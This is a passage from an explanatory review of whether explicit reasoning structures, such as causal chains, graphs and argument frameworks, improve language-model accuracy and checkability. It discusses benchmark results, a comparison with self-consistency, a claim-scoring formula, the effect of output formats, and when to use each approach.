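| DeepSeek R1, distilled 8B | MuSiQue | 8.4 | 10.7 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gaucher disease | 74.0 | 66.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gaucher disease | 67.3 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 8B | Gaucher disease | 68.9 | 67.3 | 58.4 |

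The causal chains helped a lot on MuSiQue but not on the medical questions, where all three models scored higher with the text alone. The only reasoning model, a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, lost the most. It scored 69.2 with no documents, nearly 11 points more than with the chains. With 25 questions, some of this may be chance.

The MuSiQue gains may also look bigger than they are because the text-only scores are so low. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B got 40.5% of two-hop MuSiQue questions right when given only the supporting passages. Parekh and colleagues' questions include longer chains, but their text-only system may also have dropped some of the evidence, because it cuts documents into chunks and passes on only the best matches. Their highest MuSiQue score, 38.6% with GPT-4o mini, has no text-only score from the same model to compare it with.

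One test in the study comes close to isolating the effect of the links. Qwen answered 20 questions about the price of Bitcoin using the same selected items, but as flat text instead of in the chain layout. The scores GPT-4o gave for logic fell by 28.9%, and those for correctness fell by 22.9%. This is the study's best evidence that the links themselves helped, though the test used very few questions and had no scrambled version.

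Building a graph from 20 documents took 72 to 77 seconds, and preparing the chains for each question then took about 1.2 seconds. The build time is minor when many questions share the same documents, but not when each question brings new ones. Wrong or missing links are a more serious problem, and the researchers acknowledge that performance depends on how accurately the model extracts the structure. They also warn that a format that records only causes may leave out other relevant facts.

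An explicit chain can also make a weak inference look complete, as in one example presented as a success. The question asks how susceptibility genes affect the timely treatment of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The system reasoned that the genes trigger a severe form of diabetes, that this diabetes requires diagnosis, and that early diagnosis is critical for timely treatment, so it concluded that the genes affect timely treatment. But nothing in the chain shows that the genes make treatment earlier or later. Given a graph drawn by people, the model answered that the evidence was insufficient, which seems the better answer. The explicit chain does, however, let a reader find the exact place where the inference fails.

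### Comparisons that found no gain

If extra work explains much of the benefit, much of it should disappear when both methods do the same amount. Self-consistency is a simple way to use extra model calls: the model answers several times with chain of thought, and the most common answer is used. *GraphEvoResearcher* (2026) compared this with building a graph of reasoning steps, using two calls per question for each method. Both methods scored 98 on school mathematics and 82 on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. On competition mathematics, the graph scored 92 and self-consistency scored 90.

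The researchers first concluded that graphs helped where single reasoning steps were unreliable, but withdrew the claim after a paired test didn't support it. School mathematics left almost no room for improvement, but graphs didn't help on the mixed set either, where both methods got 18% wrong. The graphs were small, averaging about five nodes, so the result may not hold for long arguments over many documents.

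Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a model write one argument for a claim and one against it, and rate the strength of each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then decides whether the claim is true. If b is the claim's starting score, s the strength of the supporting argument and a the strength of the attacking one, the final score is

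b + (1 − b)(s − a), if s is larger
b − b(a − s), if a is larger

and the system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5. The starting score can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is.

Freedman and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of chain of thought. The version with the model's own starting score and two arguments did worse than chain of thought in 17 of 22 combinations of model and question set, and averaged about 2 points lower overall. On medical claims, GPT-4o scored 83% with arguments and 85% with either chain of thought or a direct answer. Its accuracy with arguments fell to 74% when the starting score was neutral, so much of the accuracy came from the model's direct judgment of the claim, and the arguments added little. Adding arguments for and against each argument usually didn't help either.

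One explanation is that capable models already connect facts without a diagram. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) offers some support. The researchers trained a simple program to read a model's internal vectors as the model processed a set of facts and rules. The program could recover which statements depended on which, and it failed almost completely when they shuffled the labels it learned from. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026) argues instead that reasoning models still think in an essentially linear way, and proposes that they write their own graph before answering.

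It isn't clear that structure helps less as models improve. It doubled a small model's score in 2022 and added nothing in the cost-matched test of 2026, but those studies used different tasks and baselines. In *Reasoning with Graphs*, the stronger models generally gained more than Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because a weak model can't draw a correct graph. Since an older gain may have vanished, someone choosing a method today should measure it again on their own model.

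### When the format gets in the way

Asking a model for an explicit structure usually means asking for a format, and the format itself can make answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues compared several ways of getting formatted output. The strictest, JSON mode, forces a model to produce valid JSON, a standard data format. A looser option is to describe the format in the prompt, and the loosest is to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer. The researchers found that strict formats could hurt on tasks that need reasoning but help on classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better with JSON mode on a set of medical diagnosis questions, where the format limits the possible answers.

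When models answered freely and converted their answers to a structured format afterwards, they did almost as well as with free answers alone, apart from occasional conversion errors by Llama 3 8B. This considerably weakens the objection to structures, because a user can have both free reasoning and a structured record.

Part of the harm may come from the order of the fields. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a structured prompt called STAR stopped working when the required format put the conclusion first. A model writes from left to right, so it can't base an answer at the top on reasoning it writes below. The study covers only one puzzle, about a car wash, but the mechanism is general. Argument diagrams often put the conclusion at the top, so it is easy to make the same mistake when turning one into a prompt.

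Another reply is to train models on the format. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to write a graph of computations that a program then runs to get the answer. The output was up to five or six times shorter than that of models trained to reason in ordinary text, so a structure need not use more tokens. The method was more accurate than models that learned to copy example graphs, but it is unclear whether it is more accurate than a good chain of thought.

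### An answer that a reader can check

The case for structures is stronger when the aim is an answer that someone can inspect and correct. In a chain of thought, a reader can dispute a sentence but can't tell what should change as a result. In Freedman and colleagues' system, the formula settles it. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, the argument for it has a strength of 0.8 and the argument against it has a strength of 0.9:

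0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, so the system rejects the claim

A reader who finds a fallacy in the opposing argument can lower its strength to 0.5:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65, so the system accepts the claim

The researchers give a real case in which the same change, from 0.9 to 0.5, corrected a wrong answer. They also prove that strengthening an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's score. The proof covers the formula but not the quality of the arguments, so a reader who misjudges an argument can just as easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model's ratings are also as opaque as its other outputs.

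Structures can also show how much an answer depends on one source. In a demonstration of GroundWork by Vink and colleagues, an imagined lawyer examines whether the US Air Force's failure to report a gunman's criminal conviction led to a mass shooting by allowing him to buy a rifle. When the lawyer sets aside an inspector general's report, half of the supporting evidence disappears, and the rest comes mainly from the trial court's findings and the government's own brief. Someone reading a summary of the same documents would have to work this out themselves.

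People may not check an answer even when a structure makes it possible, though. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that splits a model's answers and the source papers into claims and evidence, and marks which claims have support. The 26 researchers who used it for editing tasks trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they relied on its edits just as much because doing the work themselves was tiring. The evidence that structures make checking possible is therefore much stronger than the evidence that busy people will check.

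The argument for recording exceptions is sound, but the benefit is also largely untested. Questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require chaining plain facts, and Castagna and colleagues tested models on puzzles and mathematics. A structure that stops a model from applying the 18-tonne limit to an exempt fire engine would not improve accuracy on these questions.

### How much structure to ask for

Plain chain of thought is enough when the facts form a simple chain, the model is strong and the reader can check the answer directly. The question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is an example. If accuracy matters more than the number of model calls, self-consistency is the first thing to try, since it did as well as graphs with the same number of calls and needs no new format. A small model may not be able to build a usable graph.

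Explicit links between statements are worth adding when the answer draws on several documents, or when someone will have to review or update it. It is best to let the model reason freely first, then have it number its statements and name the ones each conclusion uses. The conclusion should come last, and the source text should be kept beside the structure in case the model extracted something wrongly. The model writes this record after reasoning, so the record may not reflect how the model reached the answer, and each link still needs checking.

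Including roles and exceptions takes more work, but is worth it when a general rule might not apply to the case, when sources conflict, or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The Mill Bridge question is an example because its answer depends on whether V is on an emergency call.
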